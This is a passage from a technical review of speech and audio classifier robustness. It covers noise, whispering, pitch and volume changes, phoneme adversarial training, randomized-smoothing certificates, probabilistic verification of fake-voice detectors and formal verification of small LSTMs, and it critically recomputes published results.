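The noise bursts lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds and covered no words, yet they more than quadrupled the average error rate in conversation. Tay and colleagues chose this test because long stretches without speech can cause recognisers to output words that nobody said. Human annotators who transcribed samples from the benchmark got only 4.7% of the words wrong.

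An average over seven systems can depend heavily on one that fails. This may explain why G.711 did more damage to read speech than GSM did, even though GSM compresses speech far more. A single system's average can also be misleading. As reverberation increased, Qwen2-Audio's overall error rate rose gradually, but the rate for its worst tenth of recordings rose much faster.

The newest commercial recognisers also differ more under difficult conditions than their scores on clean speech suggest. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems in October and November 2026. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate on messages read in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, OpenAI's error rate was 8.8% and Zoom's was 34.7%, mainly because Zoom's system left out whole stretches of speech.

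Some recognition errors come from the separate program that many applications use to detect speech and discard other audio. When Mansoor and colleagues placed such a detector in front of Whisper, Whisper's error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. All the messages came from one speaker, but the pattern largely held for 107 other people. Four systems left out between 7% and 31% of these people's whispered words, and six left out less than 2%. Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal cords, a change that the usual test suites do not simulate.

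Lebryk and colleagues found that some recognisers reproduce the mistakes in familiar reference transcripts, so tests on altered public recordings may be too optimistic. Tests on synthetic voices can be too optimistic as well. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 3.7% on synthetic children's speech and 21.7% on real children reading the same words. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children.

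### Emotions and voice disorders

Robustness to noise can also differ from robustness to changes of pitch and time when there is no attacker. Tran, Kashyap and Pathirana (2026), in *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications*, trained small networks on clean recordings and altered only the test recordings. The two tasks were recognising seven emotions in the voices of two actresses and detecting voice disorders from a sustained "ah".

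Tran and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with versions whose first layer was a small simulated quantum circuit. The circuit applies a fixed transformation to each patch of four spectrogram cells, and the rest of the network learns as usual. On the emotion task, the best quantum version made 16% to 21% fewer errors than the ordinary network under changes of pitch, timing and speed, but 40% more under white noise. They reported the best of several circuit depths for each type of change, which favours the quantum versions. However, this version did best with a single layer for every type of change.

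The sizes of the changes are more informative than the comparison. The pitch shifts were drawn at random with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 semitones, so most were too small to alter how happy a voice sounds. Even so, the ordinary network's accuracy on happy speech fell from nearly 100% to 69.7%. Tran and colleagues attribute this drop to the raised pitch of happy speech, but it seems more likely that the network, which was trained on two voices, had learned very narrow cues or reacted to artefacts of the pitch-shifting software.

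Under the strongest noise, at an SNR of about 12 dB, accuracy on neutral speech fell to 28.5% for the ordinary network and 5.5% for the quantum version. Both often misclassified neutral speech as sad. Moving the recordings slightly earlier or later reduced accuracy the most overall, by between 20 and 50 points. The last layers of these networks have a separate weight for each position in time, which probably explains why such a harmless change had such a large effect.

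### Perturbing phonemes, guided by augmentation

The experiments so far tested models after ordinary training. In *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023), Qi, Chen and colleagues instead trained a recogniser, SpeechLM, against harmful perturbations and measured its errors on unfamiliar recordings. SpeechLM first converts speech into a representation based on phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and their method perturbs that representation rather than the waveform.

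The method, WAPAT, also makes an altered copy of each recording with WavAugment, a set of five augmentations: a pitch shift, added noise at SNRs from 0 to 40 dB, removal of a narrow frequency band, silenced segments and simulated reverberation. The paper gives the range of the pitch shift as 300 semitones (25 octaves) in either direction. The intended unit is presumably hundredths of a semitone, which would make the limit three semitones.

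Each training step works as follows:

1. The fixed part of the network, T, converts the recording x and its altered copy A(x) into phoneme representations z = T(x) and z′ = T(A(x)). A small random change, within the permitted limit, moves z to its starting point.
2. The program computes the gradients η and η′, the directions that most raise the recognition loss for each representation.
3. It computes a perturbation δ that raises the loss on the original and also makes the two perturbed versions lead to similar predictions.
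4. It adds δ to z and clips the result so that no value lies more than ε = 0.01 from the original representation.
5. It updates the recogniser's weights to lower the loss on this perturbed representation.

The third step uses the formula

$$\delta = \nabla_z\left[L(z, y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(z+\eta)\,\|\,p(z'+\eta')\right)\right].$$

Here L is the recognition loss for the correct transcript y, and D_KL measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The minus sign steers the search toward perturbations that affect the original and the altered copy in the same way. Qi and colleagues argue that such perturbations are more stable, because many adversarial perturbations stop working after a slight change to the input.

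The altered copies only guide the search. Unlike in ordinary augmentation, the recogniser never learns directly from them. The perturbed representation also need not correspond to any real sound, so the limit of 0.01 does not measure how large a change to the recording the network can tolerate.

### Where the improvement comes from

Qi and colleagues trained the recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks and tested it on eight other collections, including parliamentary speeches, business calls, meetings and noisy recordings from CHiME-4. They compared WAPAT with ordinary WavAugment, SpecAugment, adversarial training on the waveform, and a speech enhancer that first cleans the sound. Error rates on clean audiobooks were practically the same for all five, between 3.32% and 3.36%.

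Some of the published averages over the eight collections do not match the individual results. The table therefore includes averages recalculated from those results:

| Method | CHiME-4 | Other seven collections | All eight, recalculated | All eight, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 45.5% | 33.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% |
| WavAugment | 35.7% | 33.8% | 34.0% | 34.2% |
| Waveform adversarial training | 46.1% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 36.2% |
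| Speech enhancement | 33.6% | 35.8% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| WAPAT | 32.7% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

WAPAT still has the lowest error rate, but its lead over waveform adversarial training shrinks from 3.7 to 2.4 points. The benefit of ordinary WavAugment comes entirely from CHiME-4, whose noisy recordings resemble the noise in the augmentation. On the other seven collections, WavAugment is no better than SpecAugment, while WAPAT is about one point better than both. Waveform adversarial training gives no clear benefit anywhere, but it does not do the damage it did to the fake-voice detector discussed earlier.

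The ablation, which adds one ingredient at a time, helps to separate the causes. These are the published averages:

| Training | Word error rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 36.47% | |
| Phoneme perturbations alone | 35.18% | 1.29 points |
| WavAugment alone | 34.18% | 2.29 points |
| Both, combined in WAPAT | 32.58% | 3.89 points |

Augmentation alone helped more than the attack alone, and combining them helped most. The separate improvements add up to 3.58 points, so nearly all of WAPAT's gain could come from two independent benefits. The remaining 0.31 points are small given that some of the published averages are off by more than a point, and Qi and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

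The experiment therefore supports using both phoneme perturbations and augmentation, but not the specific claim that augmentation should guide the attack. A direct test would train one recogniser on phoneme perturbations and ordinary augmented copies together, without the guidance term. Another useful comparison would replace the search with random changes of the same size, a control the birdsong study also lacked. One result does favour guidance. WAPAT improved on the baseline for every collection with each of the five augmentations separately, whereas ordinary augmentation sometimes raised the error rate, as silencing segments did on TED talks.

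The size of the perturbation mattered, as it did for images. An epsilon of 0.005 gave an average error rate of 34.42%, 0.01 gave 32.58% and 0.015 gave 33.24%. These averages come from the same eight collections as the main results, so the chosen epsilon may fit them slightly too well.

Qi and colleagues showed better performance on unfamiliar recordings, where many conditions change at once, but they did not test the finished recogniser against adversarial attacks or separately on pitch, speed or reverberation. The recogniser also had little training data by current standards. WAPAT's error rate on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, was 36.4%, whereas Ginjala and colleagues measured 7.8% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on a later version of that collection. An improvement of one to four points from 100 hours of training speech may not carry over to a recogniser already trained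 on far more varied recordings.

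## What can be guaranteed: certificates for noise, volume, pitch and speed

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves mathematically that a classifier's label stays the same for every perturbation in a defined set, or for all but a stated share of them. Audio certificates for added signals cover every perturbation up to an extremely low limit. For volume, they cover every change up to several decibels. For pitch and tempo, the available guarantees allow large changes but apply only to the average failure rate.

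### Randomized smoothing

Most certificates for large networks rely on randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier f with a vote. Software makes many copies of a recording x, adds different Gaussian noise to each, runs f on all of them and outputs the most frequent label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\ P\left(f(x+\eta)=k\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each sample. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no added signal with an l2 norm below

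$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The formula works because adding a signal δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the labels. The winning label's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R.

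For example, take a one-second clip of the word "stop" and a σ of 0.0025. Software cannot compute p exactly, so it draws 10,000 noisy copies and calculates a lower bound. If the network labels all of them "stop", p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.198, so the radius is 0.0080. If the network labels only 9,000 copies "stop", the lower bound is about 0.89 and the radius shrinks to 0.0031.

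Park and colleagues applied this method to a small convolutional network at four noise levels. Their certified accuracy counts every clip with a correct label and a radius above zero, however small:

| σ | Keywords, certified accuracy | Keywords, median SNR | Environmental sounds, certified accuracy | Environmental sounds, median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.3% | 84.0 dB | 68.7% | 91.0 dB |
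| 0.005 | 92.6% | 78.0 dB | 68.5% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 71.9 dB | 68.2% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.1% | 65.9 dB | 65.5% | 72.9 dB |

These limits are far below ordinary room noise. Even the largest median radius, at 65.9 dB, is less than half the size of the 58.4 dB attack on fake-voice detectors discussed earlier.

The median radius is 3.198σ in every row, the same multiple as in the example. The network must therefore have given all 10,000 copies the same label for at least half of the clips behind each median, so the limit came from the number of copies rather than the network. Drawing a hundred times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 4.35σ, a gain of 2.7 dB. A larger σ would help more, and the network could probably have reached larger radii that way, because keyword accuracy hardly changed between the smallest and largest σ.

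Raising σ also has a limit, because random noise is a much milder test than the worst perturbation of the same size. At a σ of 0.02, the noise on these clips has an SNR of 34 dB, but the certificate covers only perturbations with an SNR of at least 66 dB. The gap arises because the norm of the noise over 16,000 samples is about 126σ, or 40 times the certified radius. To certify every perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB, the network would have to recognise the keyword consistently at −12 dB, in noise nearly 16 times as powerful as the speech. For a five-second clip, the required SNR would be −19 dB.

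A network without such a certificate can still handle ordinary noise well, because noise from traffic or a fan is very unlikely to match the most harmful signal.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) reduces the difficulty by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. A program matches the diffusion model's setting to σ. The classifier needs no retraining, and the guarantee remains valid because it covers the diffusion model and classifier together. This combination achieved higher certified accuracy than an ordinary classifier or one trained on noisy audio, except at small radii when σ was 0.5.

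### Waveforms, spectrograms and clipping

A smoothing guarantee applies to whichever representation the noise is added to. Park and colleagues added noise to the log-mel spectrogram as well as the waveform. At a σ of 0.02, the spectrogram gave a certified accuracy of 68.4% on environmental sounds, compared with 65.5% for the waveform. On keywords, the spectrogram was slightly worse, at 91.6% against 92.1%.

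Neither comparison shows which version is more robust, because the same σ affects spectrograms and waveforms differently, and the spectrogram test may be easier. If the spectrogram contains natural logarithms of power, a σ of 0.02 changes each cell by only about 0.09 dB, whether the cell is loud or quiet. On the waveform, the same σ produces a faint hiss that can raise a nearly silent cell by many decibels.

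The two guarantees also cover different changes. A tiny change to the waveform can add enough energy to a silent spectrogram cell to move the spectrogram outside its certified ball. That ball also contains grids that no recording could produce, because the analysis windows overlap and neighbouring cells cannot vary independently. It excludes most changes of volume. On the same logarithmic scale, a gain of 1 dB adds 0.23 to each of about 6,400 cells, a total norm of about 18, while the largest possible radius with 10,000 copies and a σ of 0.02 is 0.064.

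Park and colleagues recommend choosing the perturbation first and then the representation to certify. They suggest the waveform for gain changes, acoustic noise and transmission errors. Certifying the waveform is suitable for added noise but does little for gain, because a 1 dB increase moves the waveform about 240 times as far as their largest median certified radius.

Many programs clip samples to the range from −1 to 1 after adding noise. At a σ of 0.0025, clipping lowered certified accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1% on keywords and from 68.7% to 53.7% on environmental sounds. The total change to a keyword recording was 272 times as large as the added noise.

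The noise itself caused almost none of that change. The published SNRs imply that the clips had a root-mean-square level of 1, so many samples of the clean speech were already outside the permitted range. Clipping them changed the speech by about 68% of its norm. Clipping would usually matter much less at the level of 0.1 used in earlier examples.

The certificate is still valid for the same ball of waveforms, but it now covers the classifier and the clipping step together. It therefore applies only to a product that clips its input in the same way.

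Park and colleagues found an even larger factor, 351, when the software rescaled each noisy clip by its peak. Their formula restores the peak of the clean clip, which should hardly change anything at this noise level. The published factor would fit software that scales every peak to 1 instead. This supports their advice that researchers state exactly how they set the audio level.

### Certifying every change of volume

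Volume becomes much easier to certify if the software randomises the volume instead of the samples. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, change the volume of each copy by β decibels, where β comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already changed the volume by γ decibels, the two changes combine into one:

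$$10^{\beta/20}\left(10^{\gamma/20}x\right) = 10^{(\beta+\gamma)/20}x.$$

The vote therefore uses volumes scattered around γ instead of around zero. In the worst case, the classifier fails at every volume above some threshold, or at every volume below one. The share of correct votes then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |γ|/σ), so the label is safe for every volume change with

$$|\gamma| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

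The formula is the same as before, but the radius is now in decibels. With σ = 3 dB and p = 0.9, the radius is 3.8 dB. A volume change of this size can move the waveform by 55% of its norm, about a thousand times as far as the best median radius for added signals. The radius can be this large because volume has only one dimension, while the waveform has 16,000.

The argument requires a transformation ψ that composes exactly, which means that ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x). Volume does so in theory, but a computer rounds the samples after each change. Fischer and colleagues treat the resulting difference as an added signal and handle it as follows:

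1. They estimate a limit E that the l2 norm of the rounding error should rarely exceed.
2. For each random volume, they use ordinary smoothing to check that the label is stable within an l2 ball of radius E.
3. They count only the volumes that pass this check, which gives a lower bound p on the share of safe votes.
4. They subtract ρ, the probability that the limit E or the inner certificate is wrong. The final radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ρ).

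The test used 100 one-second keyword clips, with a σ of 3 dB and an error limit E of 0.005. Rounding a one-second clip to 16 bits once creates an error of about 0.001, so this limit leaves room for several roundings. For each clip, the method ran the network 60,000 times, on 400 noisy copies at each of 150 random volumes, which took 27 seconds.

The network labelled 93 of the 100 clips correctly before smoothing. The certified results were as follows:

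| Every volume change up to | Clips with a certified correct label |
|---|---|
| ±1 dB | 92% |
| ±2 dB | 89% |
| ±3 dB | 83% |
| ±4 dB | 69% |

The paper also gives these limits as ±1.12 to ±1.58 dB, but those numbers are the corresponding gain factors. A gain of 4 dB multiplies every sample by 1.58.

The drop at 4 dB probably comes from the small number of random volumes as well as the network's weaknesses. With 150 volumes and a ρ of about 0.05, the formula cannot give a radius above 4.1 dB, and a single failed volume lowers that limit to 3.8 dB. A clip therefore counts at 4 dB only if all 150 volumes pass.

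The 4 dB result is also less secure than the others because Fischer and colleagues estimated E only for attacks of up to 3 dB. Even within that range, they expected the limit to hold for only about 75% of recordings. It can fail for loud recordings because amplification can push samples past the 16-bit range, and turning the volume back down does not restore what was clipped. In a related test, clipping raised the rounding error far above the limit for 8 of 100 recordings.

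Robustness to volume can be guaranteed more simply. Park and colleagues note that dividing a recording by its root-mean-square level gives the same result after any positive gain, so a classifier that includes this step is insensitive to volume, apart from rounding and clipping. The experiment by Fischer and colleagues is therefore more important as a test of a method that might extend to changes without such an easy remedy than as a guarantee for volume.

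### Why pitch and speed are harder

For audio, Fischer and colleagues certified robustness only to changes of volume, not pitch or speed. In theory, their method should also cover pitch and speed, because the parameters of successive changes add. Pitch shifts of two and three semitones combine into a shift of five. Speed factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

Real software does not follow these rules exactly. Changing a recording's speed by resampling introduces interpolation errors, and speeding it up permanently removes its highest frequencies. If the classifier accepts only one second of audio, a slowed clip also loses its end. Time-stretching and pitch-shifting add phase-vocoder artefacts, and two passes smear a click more than one pass does.

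All these differences count towards the error E. For volume, an E of 0.005 was enough. A keyword clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.1 has a norm of 12.6, so an error of 1% of the norm would be 0.126, 25 times the error for volume. Certifying a ball of that radius with 10,000 noisy copies would require the network to label every copy correctly at an SNR of 8 dB. A pitch shifter that alters the waveform's phases could easily cause a larger error.

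Image rotation has the same problem, because rotated pixels fall between the points of the grid and the corners leave the frame. Fischer and colleagues reduced the resulting error by blurring each image and blackening everything outside a circle before classification. On ordinary photographs, these steps lowered the largest observed error from 76 to 0.9. For speech, a low-pass filter and a fade at both ends of the clip might have a similar effect, though the filter would remove evidence that some fake-voice detectors need.

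The image results also show how much the interpolation error can reduce precision. In a later version that corrected a software bug, Fischer and colleagues certified 85% of handwritten digits for every rotation up to 30 degrees. They certified 9% of ordinary photographs, using an error limit that held for 97% of images, although the network labelled 38% of unrotated photographs correctly. The photograph result applies only to randomly chosen rotations, because finding the worst interpolation error took too much computation.

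*TSS* (2020), another study of images, likewise separates transformations such as Gaussian blur from those with interpolation errors, such as rotation. For the second group, it uses stratified sampling, which spreads test points over the whole range of the parameter. The points must be close enough together for a norm-based certificate to cover the gaps between them.

On waveforms, the gaps between tested pitch shifts would have to be tiny. A certificate at 66 dB around a one-second tone of 440 Hz covers pitch shifts of only about 0.0000055 semitones in either direction. Covering the range from two semitones down to two up would take about 360,000 certificates. With 10,000 noisy copies for each, a single clip would need 3.6 billion runs of the network. A representation that places similar pitches close together would need fewer certificates, but they would apply to that representation rather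 than to the waveform.

### Failure rates under random changes

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a fake-voice detector makes a mistake on a randomly altered recording. This is a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't require exact composition. The method needs only the detector's output and a program that makes the altered copies, so it also works for pitch shifts, stretching and room echo.

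For a genuine recording that the detector initially labels correctly, the method has five steps:

1. Draw the parameters of the change at random, alter the recording, and record Z, the probability that the detector assigns to "genuine". The detector fails if Z is below one half.
2. Choose a negative number t and compute exp(t(Z − ½)) for each copy. The result is above 1 for every failure and above 0 for every success, so its average cannot be lower than the failure rate.
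3. Divide the copies into k groups of n, average the results in each group, and take the largest average. Choose t to make this number as small as possible.
4. Divide the number by a safety factor δ, usually 0.9, to get the bound A.
5. Estimate the probability that A is still too low, and certify the recording only if both A and this probability are small enough.

The second step is the Chernoff bound,

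$$P\left(Z<\tfrac12\right) \le \min_{t<0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(Z-1/2)}\right].$$

For a fixed t, the probability in the last step is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{n(1-\delta)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-k},$$

where c is the standard deviation of exp(tZ) divided by its average. Kushnir and colleagues required a total error probability below one in a million. With 20 groups of 1,000 copies, this is possible only if c is below about 3. For fake recordings, t is positive instead of negative.

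The Chernoff bound can be much higher than the true failure rate. If a detector assigns a probability of 0.99 to 999 of 1,000 altered copies and 0.01 to the other, it fails 0.1% of the time, but the best possible Chernoff bound is 6.3%, even before the safety factor.

Kushnir and colleagues applied the method to a detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, a network designed to find fake speech. They used 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5, half of them fake. The table shows the share of recordings with a certified failure rate below 0.1% or 5%:

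| Random change | Failure rate below 0.1% | Failure rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Low-pass filter, cut-off 2.5 to 3 kHz | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Band-pass filter, centre 200 to 1,500 Hz | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Gain, −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| High-pass filter, cut-off 0.5 to 1 kHz | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Time-stretching, factor 0.75 to 1.35 | 82.3% | 89.0% |
| Pitch-shifting, up to 6 semitones | 61.3% | 62.3% |
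| Gain, low-pass filter and Gaussian noise together | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Background noise, 15 to 30 dB SNR | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Room impulse responses | 8.3% | 11.0% |
| Band-pass filter, centre 200 to 4,000 Hz | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The detector was trained on all these types of change, but often in narrower ranges, such as pitch shifts of up to four semitones and stretching factors from 0.8 to 1.25. The training data does not explain every difference in the results, because the room responses came from the same collection as in training and still gave one of the worst results. The second band-pass filter also used the training range. It could be much narrower than the first relative to its centre frequency, so it could remove more of the speech.

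A low figure in the table may mean that the detector fails often, or only that the method could not rule out failures. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which. For pitch-shifting, the estimated probability that the bound was too low was tiny, so recordings missed the target mainly because A was too high. For noise and rooms, that probability averaged about 0.2, far above the permitted level, so many recordings could not have passed whatever A was.

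The test for noise was also stricter. Kushnir and colleagues used only 6,000 copies for it, compared with 20,000 for the other changes in the table, which lowers the largest acceptable c from about 3 to 1. The 35.3% for noise and 61.3% for pitch are therefore not a fair comparison of how much each change harms the detector.

The method's confidence is doubtful for extremely low failure rates. Kushnir and colleagues also certify rates below 0.001%, with results only slightly lower than those at 0.1%. But a detector that fails on 0.01% of random changes, ten times that limit, has a 14% chance of making no mistakes on 20,000 copies. If its scores on those copies are steady, the method would wrongly certify it. The claimed one-in-a-million chance of error depends on an approximation for c that assumes roughly normal data and can miss rare failures.

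The results in the 0.1% column are better supported. A single failure in a group of 1,000 copies pushes A above 0.1%, so every recording in that column had no failures. With no failures in 20,000 copies, a simple count limits the failure rate to 0.07% at the same confidence. For the 6,000 noisy copies, the limit is 0.23%, which is above 0.1%, so the noise result still depends on the approximation.

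Even a correct bound on the failure rate does not protect against an attacker who chooses the change. Kushnir and colleagues drew pitch shifts evenly from a range of 12 semitones. A failure rate of 5% could mean that the detector fails at every shift within a window 0.6 semitones wide. At 0.1%, the window would be 0.012 semitones wide, and an attacker could still find it by trying enough shifts. The volume certificate of Fischer and colleagues leaves no such window within its radius.

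The bound is more useful for accidental changes, if the random parameters resemble those in actual use. Pitch shifts in real recordings need not be spread evenly, although an even spread is convenient for a test. The two band-pass tests show how much the choice of range can affect the result.

Kushnir and colleagues also treated a speech synthesiser as a random source of recordings and bounded the share of its fakes that the detector accepts as genuine. For the commercial service ElevenLabs, the bound was 33%. After the detector was trained on some of the service's speech, the bound fell to 20%, but its estimated error probability was 0.4% instead of one in a million. Each bound applies only to the synthesiser it was computed for.

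### Deterministic checks of small networks

For very small networks, software can check a whole set of inputs at once, without random sampling. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) represents the permitted inputs as a star set, which is a central point plus combinations of fixed directions within linear limits. It then computes the set of possible outputs layer by layer. The network passes if the lowest possible score for the correct label is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other label.

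One of their networks distinguishes white, pink and brown noise from two features, the centre and slope of the mel spectrum over time. Two others sort recordings of Japanese vowels into nine classes, using 12 coefficients at each of 7 to 29 time steps. The permitted changes were 50% to 90% of the mean feature value. When every feature could change at every time step, the results were as follows:

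| Network | Verified at 50% | Verified at 70% | Verified at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise types | 80.3% | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| Vowels, recurrent network | 74.9% | 27.2% | 8.4% |
| Vowels, convolutional and recurrent network | 65.9% | 18.8% | 0% |

Changes at a single time step were much less harmful. The recurrent vowel network passed for every correctly labelled recording, even at 90%.

These percentages apply to a few extracted features and do not give a permitted amount of noise, pitch-shifting or stretching in the recording, even though they look large next to an SNR of 66 dB.

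Two results also give reason to doubt the guarantees. At 50%, the recurrent vowel network passed for 74.9% of recordings when all 12 features could change, but for only 68.2% when one feature could. Allowing more changes cannot make a network safer, so the two tests may have used different limits, or the calculation may be wrong.

The published rule for multiplying two sets also appears to be incorrect, because it can leave out possible values of the product. If two numbers each lie between 1 and 3, their product can be anything from 1 to 9. The rule centres the result on 2 × 2 = 4 and keeps the two original spreads of 1, so its range stops at 6. Recurrent networks of this type depend on such products, so a network that fails could be certified as robust.
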